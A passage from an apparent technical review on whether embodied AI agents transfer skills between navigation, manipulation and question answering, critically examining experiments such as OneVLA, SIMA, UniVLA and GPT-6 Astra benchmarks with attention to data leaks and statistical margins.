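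A second test, set in a simulated house and using only two questions, gave weaker results. The new model scored 99% on instructions and 89% on questions in training. On withheld words, it scored 47% on instructions and 29% on questions, compared with 37% and 24% for the best baselines.

### How withheld knowledge leaks in

The extra labels in the table marked where each object and attribute appeared in the agent's view. They were meant to speed up learning, but they also covered the withheld words. With these labels, the model trained only on instructions scored 91% on instructions with "red" or "pillar", and the model trained on both instructions and questions scored 96%. The 96% alone is therefore weak evidence of transfer from questions to instructions, because the labels account for most of it.

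Chaplot and colleagues also attached separate detectors for "red" and "pillar" to a model trained only on instructions. The model then followed "Go to the red pillar" 99% of the time in the easy setting and 82% in the hard one. A current vision-language model effectively comes with such detectors, so leaving "red" out of its robot training doesn't remove the concept from the model.

Work on transfer between robots has produced a stricter rule. *Zero-Shot Compositional Generalization for Embodied Manipulation* (2026) tests combinations of a known robot and a known task that the model has never seen together:

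$$\mathcal{H} \cap (\mathcal{O}_{\text{codec}} \cup \mathcal{O}_{\text{policy}}) = \emptyset$$

$\mathcal{H}$ is the set of tested combinations. $\mathcal{O}_{\text{codec}}$ contains the combinations used to train the action interface, and $\mathcal{O}_{\text{policy}}$ contains those used to teach the model to act on images. Under the rule, no tested combination may appear in either stage. The rule would have prevented the leak in the Doom experiment if it had been applied to words and tasks, with the extra labels counted as training data.

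*HoloBrain-0.5 Technical Report* (2026) applies a similar rule to two real robot arms, Piper and Piper-X. The models' training data included five tasks on Piper but not on Piper-X, which appeared only in other tasks. One of the models, π0, averaged 27.6% progress on the five tasks with Piper-X, but its scores ranged from 2% to 72%. With so few held-out combinations, the average depends heavily on which ones the researchers choose.

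Some recent evidence lacks such controls. *VLingNav* (2026) describes a navigation model that learned to follow moving targets described in words. It could also follow a target shown in a picture, apparently because it had learned to use pictures as goals in another navigation task. This is concept transfer on a real robot, but the evidence consists of demonstrations, with no success rate or comparison model.

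### Attempting a task without practice

An agent can attempt a new task only if it can interpret the new kind of goal and already has the actions it needs. In *Zero Experience Required*, Al-Halah, Ramakrishnan and Grauman (2022) translated new kinds of goal into a form their agent could already interpret.

They first trained a navigation agent on 500 million frames of trial and error in scanned buildings. Its task was to find the spot where a given photograph had been taken. One part of the network, the goal encoder, turned the photograph into a list of numbers that guided the search. They then trained new encoders for other kinds of goals, so that the word "chair" or a sketch of a chair produced roughly the same numbers as a photograph of one. Finally, they swapped in each new encoder and tested the agent without further practice:

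| Goal | Trained directly | Zero-shot | Fine-tuned on the new task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object, given by name | 8.0% | 11.3% | 21.9% |
| Object, given by sketch | 6.7% | 11.4% | 22.0% |
| Object, given by sound | 6.6% | 4.4% | 18.0% |
| Room, given by name | 8.9% | 11.2% | 27.9% |
| Viewpoint, given as an outline drawing | 0.8% | 5.4% | 7.4% |

The zero-shot agent beat the directly trained agent on four of the five tasks. However, the directly trained agents had at most 20 million steps of practice and rarely succeeded, so they were easy to beat. The zero-shot agent also succeeded just over 10% of the time at best. The agents in the right-hand column had practised the new task, so their results show adaptation rather than zero-shot transfer.

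"Zero experience" here means no practice at moving towards the new kind of goal. The encoders still learned from 14,000 images of objects, 20,000 of rooms and 170,000 other views, with labels from an automatic detector. All five tasks are forms of navigation that use the same four commands, so the experiment doesn't test whether anything transfers to controlling a robot arm or answering questions.

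*Towards Learning a Generalist Model for Embodied Navigation* (2023) presents NaviLLM, a model that can do embodied question answering (EQA) without having been trained on it, but the paper shows this with an example rather than a score. The model was probably trained on a similar skill, because the paper reports strong results on ScanQA, a set of questions about 3D scenes, separately from its results on unseen tasks.

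### Unfamiliar games

Google DeepMind's SIMA project tests transfer between video games. Its agents see the screen and use a keyboard and mouse, so the action interface is the same in every game. For *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (2024), the team trained separate agents, each on all but one of its games and research simulators, then tested each agent on the environment left out of its training. They compared each agent with a specialist trained only on that environment and with an agent that never received instructions.

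In an unfamiliar environment, the agents almost always did better than the agent without instructions and sometimes matched the specialist. They could follow general directions such as "go down the hill" and pick up objects by colour, which was easier because most games use the left mouse button to grab things. The specialists were better at actions specific to one game but worse at actions common across games.

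This test also had a data leak, because the team had fine-tuned the agents' image encoders on footage from some of the games, including ones that an agent was supposed to be seeing for the first time. The team didn't use footage from Goat Simulator 3, and the agent still did about as well as the specialist in that game. However, that specialist had relatively little training data, which made it easier to match. The team also trained only one agent for each comparison, so chance differences between training runs could have affected the results.

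*SIMA 2* (2025) describes a successor to the SIMA agent, built on Gemini Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller general-purpose models. The team tested it in two games it had not been trained on, Minecraft and the Viking survival game ASKA. In Minecraft, it completed 26 of 50 kinds of task, compared with two for the original agent. The tests are also hard for people. On their first attempts, experienced players who were new to both games succeeded at about 19% of a sample of the Minecraft tasks and 32% of a sample of the ASKA tasks.

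The team also ran unmodified Gemini models on the training games. Flash-Lite succeeded 3.2% of the time and the larger Pro model 7.0%, so general knowledge from the web was not enough to play well. The paper gives no such scores for Minecraft or ASKA, and the team trained no specialist on either, so it is unclear how much of the agent's success in these two games came from practice in other games and how much from Gemini's existing knowledge. Success in ASKA is better evidence of transfer because the game came out in June 2024, whereas the web has a lot of material about Minecraft.

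The team later let the agent practise in ASKA, with Gemini setting tasks and scoring the attempts. Its performance improved, but those later scores measure adaptation rather than zero-shot transfer.

A shared interface makes such tests possible but limits what they can show about manipulation, since picking up a stone takes only a mouse click. The held-out games share many activities with the training games, such as gathering, building and fighting, so they test transfer to new worlds more than transfer between task families.

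### Measuring transfer

The transfer ratio compares the gain from training on a source task with the gain from training on the target itself:

$$\text{transfer ratio} = \frac{S - U}{D - U}$$

*S* is the target score after source training, *D* is the score after direct training on the target, and *U* is the score without either. A ratio of 1 means source training was as good as direct training, 0 means it made no difference, and a negative value means it lowered the score.

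The same formula gives a rough value for the Doom experiment. The model trained on one task provides *U*, and its near-100% accuracy on familiar words can stand in for *D*. The ratio is (86 − 63)/(100 − 63), or about 0.6, for instructions and (53 − 31)/(100 − 31), or about 0.3, for questions.

With several tasks, the results form a source-by-target matrix. Here is an invented one for agents that start from the same pretrained model, with transfer ratios in brackets:

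| Trained on | Navigation test | Manipulation test | EQA test |
|---|---|---|---|
| No task | 10% | 5% | 48% |
| Navigation | 70% | 15% (0.25) | 53% (2.5) |
| Manipulation | 4% (−0.1) | 45% | 49% (0.5) |
| EQA | 40% (0.5) | 5% (0) | 50% |

Navigation training raises the manipulation score by 10 points, a quarter of the 40-point gain from direct training. Manipulation training makes navigation worse, perhaps because the agent has learned to stay put and reach for things. Transfer can therefore work in only one direction, and averaging over the matrix would hide this.

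The ratio of 2.5 in the EQA column is meaningless. The questions are so easy to guess that direct training adds only two points, so a five-point gain from transfer produces a large ratio. With 100 episodes per score, the true benefit of direct training could plausibly be anywhere from −12 to +16 points. It is better to report the gain in points alongside each ratio, and to omit the ratio when direct training barely helps.

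A transfer ratio means little unless researchers also report how long they trained the direct agent. In the experiment by Al-Halah and colleagues, an agent trained directly on outline drawings scored 0.8%, and the zero-shot agent scored 5.4%. They don't report *U*, but if it was zero, the ratio is 6.75, from a gain of about five points. When they kept training the direct agent, it caught up after 416 million steps, which would bring the ratio down to 1.

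Taylor and Stone (2009), in *Transfer Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains*, describe several measures for agents that go on to practise the target task. (One of theirs is also called the transfer ratio, but it compares total reward over the whole of training.) Two of the others are common:

- **Jumpstart** is the improvement in the agent's score before it has practised the target task. In the formula above, it is *S* − *U*.
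- **Time to threshold** is the practice an agent needs to reach a chosen score. Researchers compare this time with and without source training.

Jumpstart doesn't measure how the agent learns afterwards, and time to threshold depends on a somewhat arbitrary target score. Taylor and Stone therefore recommend using several measures together. They also warn that none of these measures is suitable for comparing different domains, so a ratio of 0.5 in a video game doesn't mean the same amount of transfer as 0.5 on a robot arm.

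Researchers also have to decide whether to count the time spent training on the source task. *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020) calls the setting "weak transfer" if this time is ignored and "strong transfer" if it is included. The choice makes a large difference to the results of Al-Halah and colleagues. Their directly trained agents needed 507 million steps in total to match the zero-shot scores on all five tasks, but the original photograph-finding agent had already used 500 million frames. If those frames count, transfer took only slightly less training than the direct approach across the five tasks, although any further task would need almost no extra training.

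### Related and unrelated practice

An agent may improve at a target task because the source task taught it something relevant, or simply because it got used to the robot. An unrelated source task can help to distinguish the two. Li, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *EmbodiedEvo*, tried this with GPT-6 Astra, which controlled a simulated robot by writing code. It practised each task in one scene and saved useful code and written lessons. New copies of the model then attempted 12 target tasks with saved material from the same task, a related task or a mismatched one:

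| Source of the saved material | Gain in success rate over no material |
|---|---|
| Same task | 21.4 points |
| Related task | 14.7 points |
| Mismatched task | 16.7 points |

The same-task material tests adaptation, while the other two rows test transfer without practice at the target task. With five scenes per task, the mismatched material's two-point lead amounts to roughly one episode, so it is not evidence that unrelated practice is better. But without the mismatched condition, the 14.7-point gain would have looked like evidence that related tasks share skills. Li and colleagues suggest that much of the benefit came from general habits, such as moving in small steps and checking that an object is still in the gripper.

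The benefit also depends on the model. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Explore, Execute, Evolve*, gave two models saved material from a different LIBERO task. First-attempt success rose from 30% to 44% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol but fell from 60% to 56% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The fall is small enough that it could be due to chance. Both models finished faster, so measuring only success would have missed a benefit for Opus.

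### A test for all three task families

The Doom design can be extended to manipulation. Suppose a simulated robot uses one interface to drive, move its arm and gripper, and reply in text. The agent first practises navigation, manipulation and question answering with ordinary objects until it is competent at all three. If it later fails with a new word, the most likely reason is that it doesn't understand the word, because it has already learned skills such as closing the gripper.

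The researchers then introduce 40 unfamiliar objects with invented names, such as "dax", and teach the names in different task families:

| Names | Where the agent learns them |
|---|---|
| 1–10 | only in navigation |
| 11–20 | only in manipulation |
| 21–30 | only in question answering |
| 31–40 | nowhere |

All 40 objects appear as scenery in all three families, so none looks more familiar than another. The researchers move objects between groups in further training runs, in case some are easier to recognise. They then test every name in all three families, using the matched groups of four episodes described earlier. Both objects in a test room come from the same row of the table. Otherwise the agent could find the dax by ruling out an object it already knew, much as the Doom agent may have relied on familiar words.

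The results from a single agent form a source-by-target matrix. Suppose the agent scores 80% in the manipulation test on names it learned in manipulation, 43% on names it learned in navigation, and 6% on names it never learned. The transfer ratio from navigation to manipulation is (43 − 6)/(80 − 6), or 0.5. The unlearned names also control for any general benefit of training, which would raise the scores on them too.

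Testing transfer between whole tasks requires separate agents. To test transfer to manipulation, researchers could train one agent on navigation and question answering, another directly on manipulation, and a third for equally long on something unrelated, such as driving to map coordinates. The third agent's score would replace *U* in the transfer ratio. A VLA that has never practised with its gripper will probably fail however well it understands the instruction. Researchers could avoid this by giving every agent a ready-made "pick up" command, as in ALFRED, but the test would no longer measure grasping.

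Finally, researchers have to check what the pretrained model could already do. Before any robot training, they can show it photographs of the 40 objects and ask it to match them to their names. Its accuracy should be no better than chance. With real words such as "red", it will be far higher. A test with such words can still show whether the model can apply what it learned in pretraining when controlling a robot arm, but not that it learned the words' meanings from navigation. For whole tasks, the equivalent check is to run the unmodified model on the held-out task through the same interface. If the developer hasn't disclosed the training data, outsiders can't rule out that it included similar robot recordings, so objects designed after the model's release are safer.

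## Does training on one kind of task help with another?

Most of the evidence on transfer between navigation and manipulation comes from joint training, in which researchers train one model on several task families together. The model has practised every family it is tested on, so the results don't measure zero-shot transfer. They can still show whether navigation data improves manipulation, or the reverse. This requires a comparison model that differs only in its training data, which many papers on joint models don't include.

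### OneVLA

*OneVLA* (Zhang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct recent comparison. Its model starts from a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters and outputs 11 numbers at each step. Four are probabilities for moving forward, turning left, turning right and stopping. The other seven control a robot arm and its gripper. In training, each example affects only the numbers for its own task, but navigation and manipulation use the same network.

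Zhang and colleagues trained one version of their model on navigation, one on manipulation and one on both, for the same number of steps. They tested navigation in unfamiliar buildings, using the continuous versions of Room-to-Room (R2R) and RxR. The navigation scores are oracle success rates, so an agent only had to pass close to the goal. They tested manipulation in SimplerEnv, which simulates a real robot arm, on four tasks such as putting a carrot on a plate.

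| Test | Trained on one family | Trained on both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2R, oracle success | 48.8% | 56.1% | 7.3 points |
| RxR, oracle success | 33.6% | 42.9% | 9.3 points |
| SimplerEnv, success | 40.7% | 46.2% | 5.5 points |

All three scores rose, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that the two task families help each other. The manipulation result is much weaker than the table suggests, because each model attempted each of the four tasks only 24 times. A gain of 5.5 points is about five extra successes in 96 attempts. (No whole number of successes in 96 gives exactly 46.2%. The nearest possibilities are 44 and 45.) The usual margin of error for a difference between two success rates is

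$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}} = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.407 \times 0.593}{96} + \frac{0.462 \times 0.538}{96}} \approx 0.14$$

where *p* is each model's success rate and *n* the number of attempts. The approximate 95% interval for the gain therefore runs from −8.5 to +19.5 points. If joint training made no difference at all, chance would still produce a gap this large, in one direction or the other, about 44% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 5.5 points, researchers would need nearly 1,300 attempts by each model. They could manage with fewer if both models started from identical layouts and the analysis compared them layout by layout.

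The navigation gains are much better supported. The R2R test has 1,839 episodes, so the same formula gives a margin of 3.2 points and an interval from 4.1 to 10.5. The RxR gain would exceed its margin even if the test had only about 210 episodes, and it has far more. These intervals are somewhat too narrow, because the R2R episodes take place in only 11 buildings and an agent that copes badly with one building will fail many episodes there. They also leave out differences between training runs. Two models trained on identical data can differ by a few points, and Zhang and colleagues report only one score for each condition.

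Oracle success counts an episode as a success if the agent passes near the goal at any point, so an agent that wanders further can score higher without understanding its instructions any better. A plain success rate would show whether the jointly trained agent also stopped in the right place more often.

### What equal training steps control for

The models trained for the same number of steps, so longer training doesn't explain why the joint model did better. Equal steps also put the joint model at some disadvantage. Zhang and colleagues drew navigation and manipulation data in a ratio of 6 to 4. If they used that ratio and the same batch size here, the joint model saw 40% as many manipulation examples as the manipulation-only model and 60% as many navigation examples as the navigation-only model.

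However, a model that trains too long on a small set of demonstrations may start to memorise them. In that case, a manipulation-only model might have scored higher if its training had stopped earlier, and the joint model might have gained from seeing the demonstrations less often rather than from learning to navigate. Researchers could check this by testing each single-task model at several points in training on a separate set of episodes, then using the best version in the comparison.

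The joint model may also have had other extra training data. Its three scores are identical to those of a model elsewhere in the paper that was trained on the "complete dataset" in a single stage. The full OneVLA recipe uses general questions about images and worked examples of reasoning alongside the robot data. If the single-task models lacked this extra data, some of the gain could have come from it.

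Training order mattered more than joint training. When Zhang and colleagues started with manipulation, then added navigation and finally reasoning examples, R2R oracle success rose from 56.1% to 68.6% and SimplerEnv success from 46.2% to 64.5%, again with equal steps. The 18.3-point manipulation gain is outside the margin of error. But both versions used navigation data, so the gain comes from the schedule and doesn't measure transfer. Testing a manipulation-only model trained in stages would show how much of the final 64.5% depends on navigation data.

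Even the number of future actions the model predicts at once had a larger effect. The final model scored 64.5% on SimplerEnv when predicting five actions and 50.3% when predicting eight. A comparison between two separately designed models could therefore easily hide or exaggerate a five-point transfer effect.

### Models that cover both families

UniVLA, described in *Learning to Act Anywhere with Task-centric Latent Actions* (Bu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), is an earlier model trained on both kinds of data. It learns from videos that have no record of the robot's commands. One network compares two frames about a second apart and summarises the change in four tokens, each chosen from 16 possibilities. A second network learns to predict these tokens from the current image and an instruction. Bu and colleagues then add a small decoder for each robot to turn the tokens into movements, and fine-tune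 the model separately for each benchmark.

On LIBERO, the average success rate was 92.5% after pretraining on one manipulation dataset and 95.2% after pretraining on the full mixture of manipulation, navigation and human video. The full mixture added all the other sources at once, so the 2.7-point gain doesn't show how much navigation contributed. LIBERO is also a poor test of pretraining because, as Kadam and Parsa point out, three models with no robot pretraining score comparably to the best models on it.

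UniVLA's oracle success on R2R was 47.1%, 29.6 points higher than OpenVLA's after fine-tuning on the same data. Navigation pretraining may explain part of this gap, because OpenVLA was pretrained only on manipulation, but UniVLA also used human video, a different form of action and a record of its own previous action. That record could matter a great deal in navigation, where an agent that sees only one image may not know whether it has already turned.

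The Qwen Team (2026) pretrained Qwen-VLA on a mixture that was 74.2% robot manipulation and 7.5% navigation, with the rest coming from human video, simulated movements, and images with text. It succeeded in 57.5% of R2R episodes and 59.6% of RxR episodes, compared with 56.9% and 52.9% for StreamVLN, a navigation specialist. On RxR, it reached the goal more often than StreamVLN but followed the described routes less closely. These are good results for a model that can also control robot arms, but the two systems differ in too many ways for the comparison to measure transfer.

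The paper has no version of Qwen-VLA trained without navigation data. Its closest experiment combined two manipulation datasets from different robots:

| Test | Trained on this robot only | Trained on both robots |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge (one arm) | 62.8% | 63.0–63.3% |
| RoboCasa (humanoid with two arms) | 53.4% | 52.1–53.2% |

The ranges cover three ways of fitting the two robots' commands into one network. Joint training made almost no difference in either direction, even though both datasets involved handling objects. This result is useful to a developer who wants one model for several robots, but it gives no evidence that training on one robot's data improved performance on the other.

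On six groups of tasks with a real two-armed robot, a version of Qwen-VLA that started from the pretrained model succeeded 83.6% of the time, compared with 48.5% for one that learned only from demonstrations on that robot. Three-quarters of the pretraining data was for manipulation, so the gain from pretraining can't be credited to navigation.

One demonstration may show transfer from navigation to manipulation. The Qwen Team told the pretrained model to "approach" objects such as sunglasses, and the arm moved towards them, although that verb almost never occurs in the model's manipulation data. The model could have learned the verb from navigation instructions, but also from ordinary text and images. The team did not test a comparison model trained without the navigation data.

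An older model, CrossFormer (2024), from Doshi, Walke and colleagues, uses one network for manipulation, navigation, walking and flying, with separate output layers for different kinds of robot. It matched specialist models, but there was no clear evidence that data from one kind of robot improved performance on another. As with Qwen-VLA's two arms, this shows that one network can hold several abilities, possibly without sharing much between them.

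### Adding navigation data to a robot arm

The most detailed experiment on whether training on navigation helps with manipulation is in *Pushing the Limits of Cross-Embodiment Learning for Manipulation and Navigation* (Yang, Glossop and colleagues, 2024), which trained a policy to reach a goal shown in a photograph. The photograph might show the end of a corridor for a wheeled robot, or the gripper holding a particular toy for an arm with a wrist camera.

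The wrist camera points down at the table, so lowering the arm changes its picture in much the same way as driving forwards changes the picture from a wheeled robot. Yang and colleagues used this similarity to line up the commands: "forward" for a wheeled robot became "down" for the arm, and "left" stayed "left". They then varied the training data and ran each policy 20 times on each of five tasks with a real arm:

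| Training data | Reach one of two objects | Grasp in clutter | Grasp new objects in clutter | Toy kitchen | Shelf | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation only | 70% | 65% | 20% | 70% | 30% | 51% |
| + GNM | 80% | 75% | 50% | 65% | 50% | 64% |
| + GNM and driving | 80% | 80% | 50% | 80% | 65% | 71% |
| + driving and M3ED | 65% | 55% | 25% | 70% | 35% | 50% |

GNM contains navigation recordings from several robots, and M3ED contains recordings from moving robots and vehicles. Navigation and driving data made up about half of the joint policy's training mixture. The 20-point gain from GNM and driving data has a margin of error of about 13 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance in the test runs. Most of the gain came from new objects and the shelf, where the policy had to judge distances and positions it hadn't seen in training.

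This is stronger evidence than OneVLA's that navigation data can help a robot arm, but it applies to a narrower case. The policy was small by current standards, at 186 million parameters, and wasn't built on a vision-language model. A modern VLA starts with considerable knowledge of rooms and objects, so it may have less to learn from navigation recordings.

Results on whether manipulation data helps navigation are too inconsistent to support a conclusion. Yang and colleagues report that it improved navigation by 5 to 7 percentage points, but acknowledge that this could be variation between test runs. Even the direction of the effect is uncertain, because their detailed scores for three robots average 63% with navigation data alone, about 70% with manipulation data added, and about 55% with both manipulation and driving data added. In the paper's text, a drone has a 95% success rate with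 and without the extra data, but in the detailed scores the same drone's rate is between 40% and 80%.

They also tested the joint policy on Mobile ALOHA, a wheeled robot with arms that was not in the training data. The policy had to drive to a table, pick up an egg and put it on a plate, and it succeeded half the time. It had learned driving and grasping from different robots, so this was a new combination. There was no comparison policy, however, and two separate specialist policies, one steering the base and the other the arm, might have done as well.

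Tasks within one family are easier to combine. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Versatile Embodied Navigation*, trained one agent to find a place from a photograph, a sound, the name of an object or a written instruction. All four tasks used the same simulated buildings, movements and rule for success, so only the description of the goal differed. The joint agent did as well as or better than four separately trained agents and was about a quarter of their combined size. Adding more of the tasks generally helped. An agent that learns to avoid walls while looking for a washing machine can reuse that ability when it follows a sound, but it is less clear what it could reuse when it picks up an object.

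### When extra data does harm

Joint training can also make a model worse, which researchers call negative transfer. Yang and colleagues found severe cases when they added the datasets in GNM one at a time:

| Navigation data added | Setting | Reach one of two objects | Grasp new objects in clutter | Toy kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 70% | 20% | 70% |
| SACSoN | indoors | 80% | 35% | 70% |
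| GO Stanford | indoors | 65% | 35% | 75% |
| Cory Hall | indoors | 55% | 20% | 70% |
| SCAND | pavements | 55% | 20% | 45% |
| RECON | off-road | 50% | 20% | 60% |
| TartanDrive | trails | 25% | 10% | 0% |
| Seattle | trails | 20% | 10% | 10% |

(A fourth task, grasping familiar objects in clutter, is missing here because one of its published scores, 6%, is impossible with 20 attempts.)

Only SACSoN and GO Stanford raised the average over these tasks, and with 60 attempts per row those gains could be due to chance. The two trail datasets cut the average from 53% to less than 14%, far more than chance could explain. Yang and colleagues suggest that indoor recordings help because they contain sharp angles and objects with clear edges. Size may also matter, since the Seattle dataset is the smallest and a policy may learn little from seeing the same few recordings repeatedly. But Cory Hall is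 also small, and adding it lowered the average far less, so size alone doesn't account for the pattern.

These results show that "navigation data" is too broad a category for a claim about transfer. Researchers who tested only SACSoN would report a small benefit to manipulation, while those who tested only TartanDrive would report a large drop in performance.

The Qwen Team reports smaller losses in a much larger model. Training on actions improved control but slightly lowered some scores on navigation and on questions about images. The team suggests balancing the training objectives better and using separate modules for some abilities.

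Several things can cause such losses. The tasks may require conflicting changes to the network's shared parameters, for example if "move to the cup" means turning the wheels in one dataset and moving the wrist in another. A small network may also lack the capacity to learn both tasks. In the experiments by Yang and colleagues, a joint policy with 27 million parameters averaged 33% on manipulation, compared with 51% for the larger manipulation-only policy. They don't report a manipulation-only policy of the smaller size, so the loss may have come from size alone.

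A third cause is specific to models that start from a vision-language model, to which developers usually attach a new, untrained component that produces the actions. Kadam and Parsa explain that errors from this component can damage what the rest of the model learned earlier. One remedy is to stop those errors from changing the rest of the model. The Qwen Team instead trains the new component alone first, on text and movements without images.

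The choice of data also matters in that first stage. Without it, the model succeeded 60.9% of the time on SimplerEnv. Pretraining the action component only on real robot movements lowered this to 51.0%, while a mixture of 80% real and 20% simulated movements raised it to 71.1%. So even data from the same task family can lower the success rate if the mixture is wrong.

### Why joint training might help

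At least four mechanisms could produce a gain, and they have different implications for whether navigation and manipulation share a skill.

The first is shared visual features. Navigation recordings show furniture, doorways and objects from many angles, and a network that learns to pick these out may need fewer demonstrations to handle them. If this explains the transfer, the images matter more than the movements. Qwen-VLA provides some support. When the Qwen Team added captions, questions about images and similar material to the robot data, success rose from 51.1% to 56.0% on RoboCasa and from 81.8% to 86.4% on RoboTwin 2.0, a two-arm benchmark. It barely changed on LIBERO and SimplerEnv. Since data with no robot movements can improve manipulation, some of the benefit of navigation data could come from its images and text.

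Pretrained visual features may not suit every task equally. Majumdar and colleagues used CortexBench, a set of tests they introduced in 2023, to compare networks pretrained to turn images into features for robot policies. No network was best across walking, navigation and manipulation. Those networks are old, and a better one could still be best at everything, but the result gives reason to doubt that whatever improves vision for navigation will automatically improve it for grasping.

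A second possibility is shared language grounding. A model that learns the word "plate" from instructions to walk past a plate may then more easily locate one it has to pick up. This could have contributed to OneVLA's gains, because both of its task families use instructions. It can't explain the 2024 results, because Yang and colleagues gave the policy its goals as photographs, without language. Web data can also teach words. According to Kadam and Parsa, tests of the VLA π0.5 showed that web data mainly helped with objects missing from the robot data, while data from other robots and places was important for working in unfamiliar homes.

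Yang and colleagues favour a third explanation, the shared geometry of approaching a target. Both a wheeled robot and an arm with a wrist camera have to work out where the target is and how each movement will change the view. Similarly, UniVLA's learned tokens sometimes group a movement seen through a wrist camera with a robot's movement through a building. Bu and colleagues illustrate this with selected examples, which show that the model can represent the two movements alike, but not that doing so improves its performance.

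To test their explanation, Yang and colleagues removed the goal photograph. Adding navigation data raised success at grasping new objects from 20% to 55% with the photograph, but only from 40% to 45% without it. They conclude that the benefit depends on relating the current view to a goal. But each percentage comes from 20 attempts, so the 30-point difference between the two gains has a margin of error of about 41 points. The task was also easier without the photograph, because grasping any object counted as a success.

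The researchers also measured how well the policy's internal features predicted the time left before reaching the goal. The proportion of variation explained rose from 0.70 to 0.74 for new objects in clutter and from 0.61 to 0.64 for the shelf. This fits the geometric explanation, but the changes are small, and better prediction may have accompanied the improvement without causing it.

The last mechanism is regularisation, which discourages a model from fitting its training examples too closely. Almost any additional data might do this, so a gain would not be evidence of a shared skill. The 2024 results suggest that regularisation is not the whole explanation. Driving and M3ED data left the average at 50%, while GNM and driving data raised it to 71%. If any extra data were enough, both mixtures should have helped. The driving and M3ED mixture may still have had a regularising benefit that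 some other harm cancelled out.

### Experiments that could separate the mechanisms

Researchers could distinguish the explanations by altering the navigation data while keeping its quantity the same. Suppose a model trained on manipulation and ordinary navigation data scores 10 points higher on manipulation than a model trained on manipulation alone. They could then train further models on three altered versions of the navigation data. Each mechanism predicts a different pattern:

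| Change to the navigation data | Shared vision | Shared language | Shared geometry | Regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap instructions between routes | gain remains | gain disappears | gain remains | gain remains |
| Reverse left and right in the actions | gain remains | gain mostly remains | gain shrinks or reverses | gain remains |
| Swap instructions and randomise actions | gain disappears | gain disappears | gain disappears | gain remains |

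The second row works because a network can learn to recognise a doorway whether the recorded action is "left" or "right", as long as the rule is consistent. But a model that has learned the wrong direction from navigation should have trouble using that knowledge to guide its arm. Object names would still match the images, so most of any benefit from language should remain.

In practice, the predictions are less clear-cut, because random actions could damage the model as well as remove useful information, and several mechanisms could operate at once. Replacing the navigation data with more questions about images would help with the first problem, since it adds meaningful data without movement. OneVLA's equal-step comparison has none of these controls, so its navigation gains could come from any of the four mechanisms.

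Experiments should also vary the amount of manipulation data, because an extra source of data is likely to help most when the model has few demonstrations. Suppose a manipulation-only model scores 30% after 100 demonstrations and 45% after 200, and a model trained jointly on navigation and manipulation reaches 45% after 100. Adding the navigation data would then help as much as about 100 more manipulation demonstrations. With 2,000 demonstrations, it might not help at all. Zhang and colleagues tested only one amount of data, so their gain of 5.5 points, even if real, doesn't show how much navigation data helps in general.

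### Joint training and shared skills

A gain from joint training is weaker evidence of a shared skill than successful zero-shot transfer, because a jointly trained model has practised the target task. OneVLA learned to control an arm from manipulation data before Zhang and colleagues tested it on tasks with carrots and plates. If the jointly trained version is better, navigation training might have taught it about plates, improved its vision or kept it from memorising demonstrations, and the manipulation data could have supplied everything else.

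In a well-controlled zero-shot test, practice on the target task can't explain success. Regularisation might make a robot arm steadier, but it couldn't explain how a model identifies the "dax" if that word had appeared only in its navigation training.

The absence of a gain is also ambiguous. Qwen-VLA scored about the same on Bridge with and without data from a second robot. The model may have learned nothing from that robot, or it may have learned something that the Bridge data had already taught it. Two datasets can therefore teach the same skill even if adding one to the other doesn't improve the score.

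Researchers can get both kinds of evidence from one joint model by teaching it some invented names only in navigation, much as Chaplot and colleagues withheld words in their Doom experiment. Comparing its overall manipulation score with that of a manipulation-only model would show whether navigation data helps with manipulation. Researchers could also ask the joint model to pick up the objects with those names, to test whether a word learned in one task works in the other.

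## What do general-purpose models that control robots show about transfer?

In joint training, researchers choose the data, so they can compare a model trained on navigation with one that wasn't, which isn't possible with general-purpose language models. GPT-6 Astra can control robot arms, humanoids and wheeled robots with one set of weights, and the researchers who test it usually add no robot training. Its ability could be transfer on a very large scale, from text, code and images to physical control, but outsiders don't know everything OpenAI trained it on, and the test set-ups often give it a lot of help.

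### From images to movements

The harness gives the language model a few commands, and conventional robot software turns each one into joint movements. In *EmbodiedEvo*, Li and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra commands for reading the instruction, getting camera images and the robot's current position, and moving a gripper to a chosen point. The model wrote a short Python program that combined these commands, ran it, looked at the result and wrote the next one.

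In one simulated episode, the model had to stack an orange, a blue and a yellow block and then return the arm to its starting position. Its first movement program placed the left gripper above the orange block. A wrist-camera image showed that the gripper was out of line, so the model realigned it before lowering it, closing it and lifting the block. The model then checked another image to make sure the gripper still held the block, and carried it slowly, because a block had slipped out during earlier practice. The task took 15 programs and 395 of the 400 permitted movements.

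These checks matter because a correct command can still fail physically. In a game of tic-tac-toe, an agent without practice twice moved its gripper to the intended position, closed it and lifted nothing. It used 367 of its 1,100 movements to pick up the first ring and ran out before finishing the game.

This kind of agent has to read, judge positions in images, do some geometry, write programs and notice its mistakes. It could have learned much of this without a robot, since debugging a program also means running it, looking at what went wrong and trying again.

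### Twelve benchmarks, with demonstrations and extra steps

*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* covers a wider range of robots than any other test of a single model described here. The research team ran GPT-6 Astra on 12 simulated benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Robot or task | Best earlier result listed | GPT-6 Astra, usual step limit | GPT-6 Astra, up to 10 times the steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
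| LIBERO-PRO | one arm, altered tasks | 92.6% | 98.3% | 99.3% |
| LIBERO-Long++ | one arm, clutter | 82.0% | 97.5% | 100.0% |
| LIBERO-Ultra-Long | one arm, long tasks | 44.0% | 82.2% | 98.9% |
| RoboLab | tabletop arm | 42.9% | 57.1% | 69.2% |
| RoboDojo | two arms | 31.4% | 27.6% | 81.9% |
| DexJoCo | dexterous hands | 40.3% | 78.2% | 87.3% |
| Bench2Dex | dexterous hands | 25.5% | 25.6% | 61.5% |
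| SIMPLE | humanoid | 92.5% | 97.5% | 98.8% |
| BEHAVIOR | mobile robot, housework | 14.8% | 37.0% | not run |
| R2R, continuous | navigation | 81.3% | 85.0% | 88.0% |
| RxR, continuous | navigation | 76.5% | 84.0% | 90.0% |
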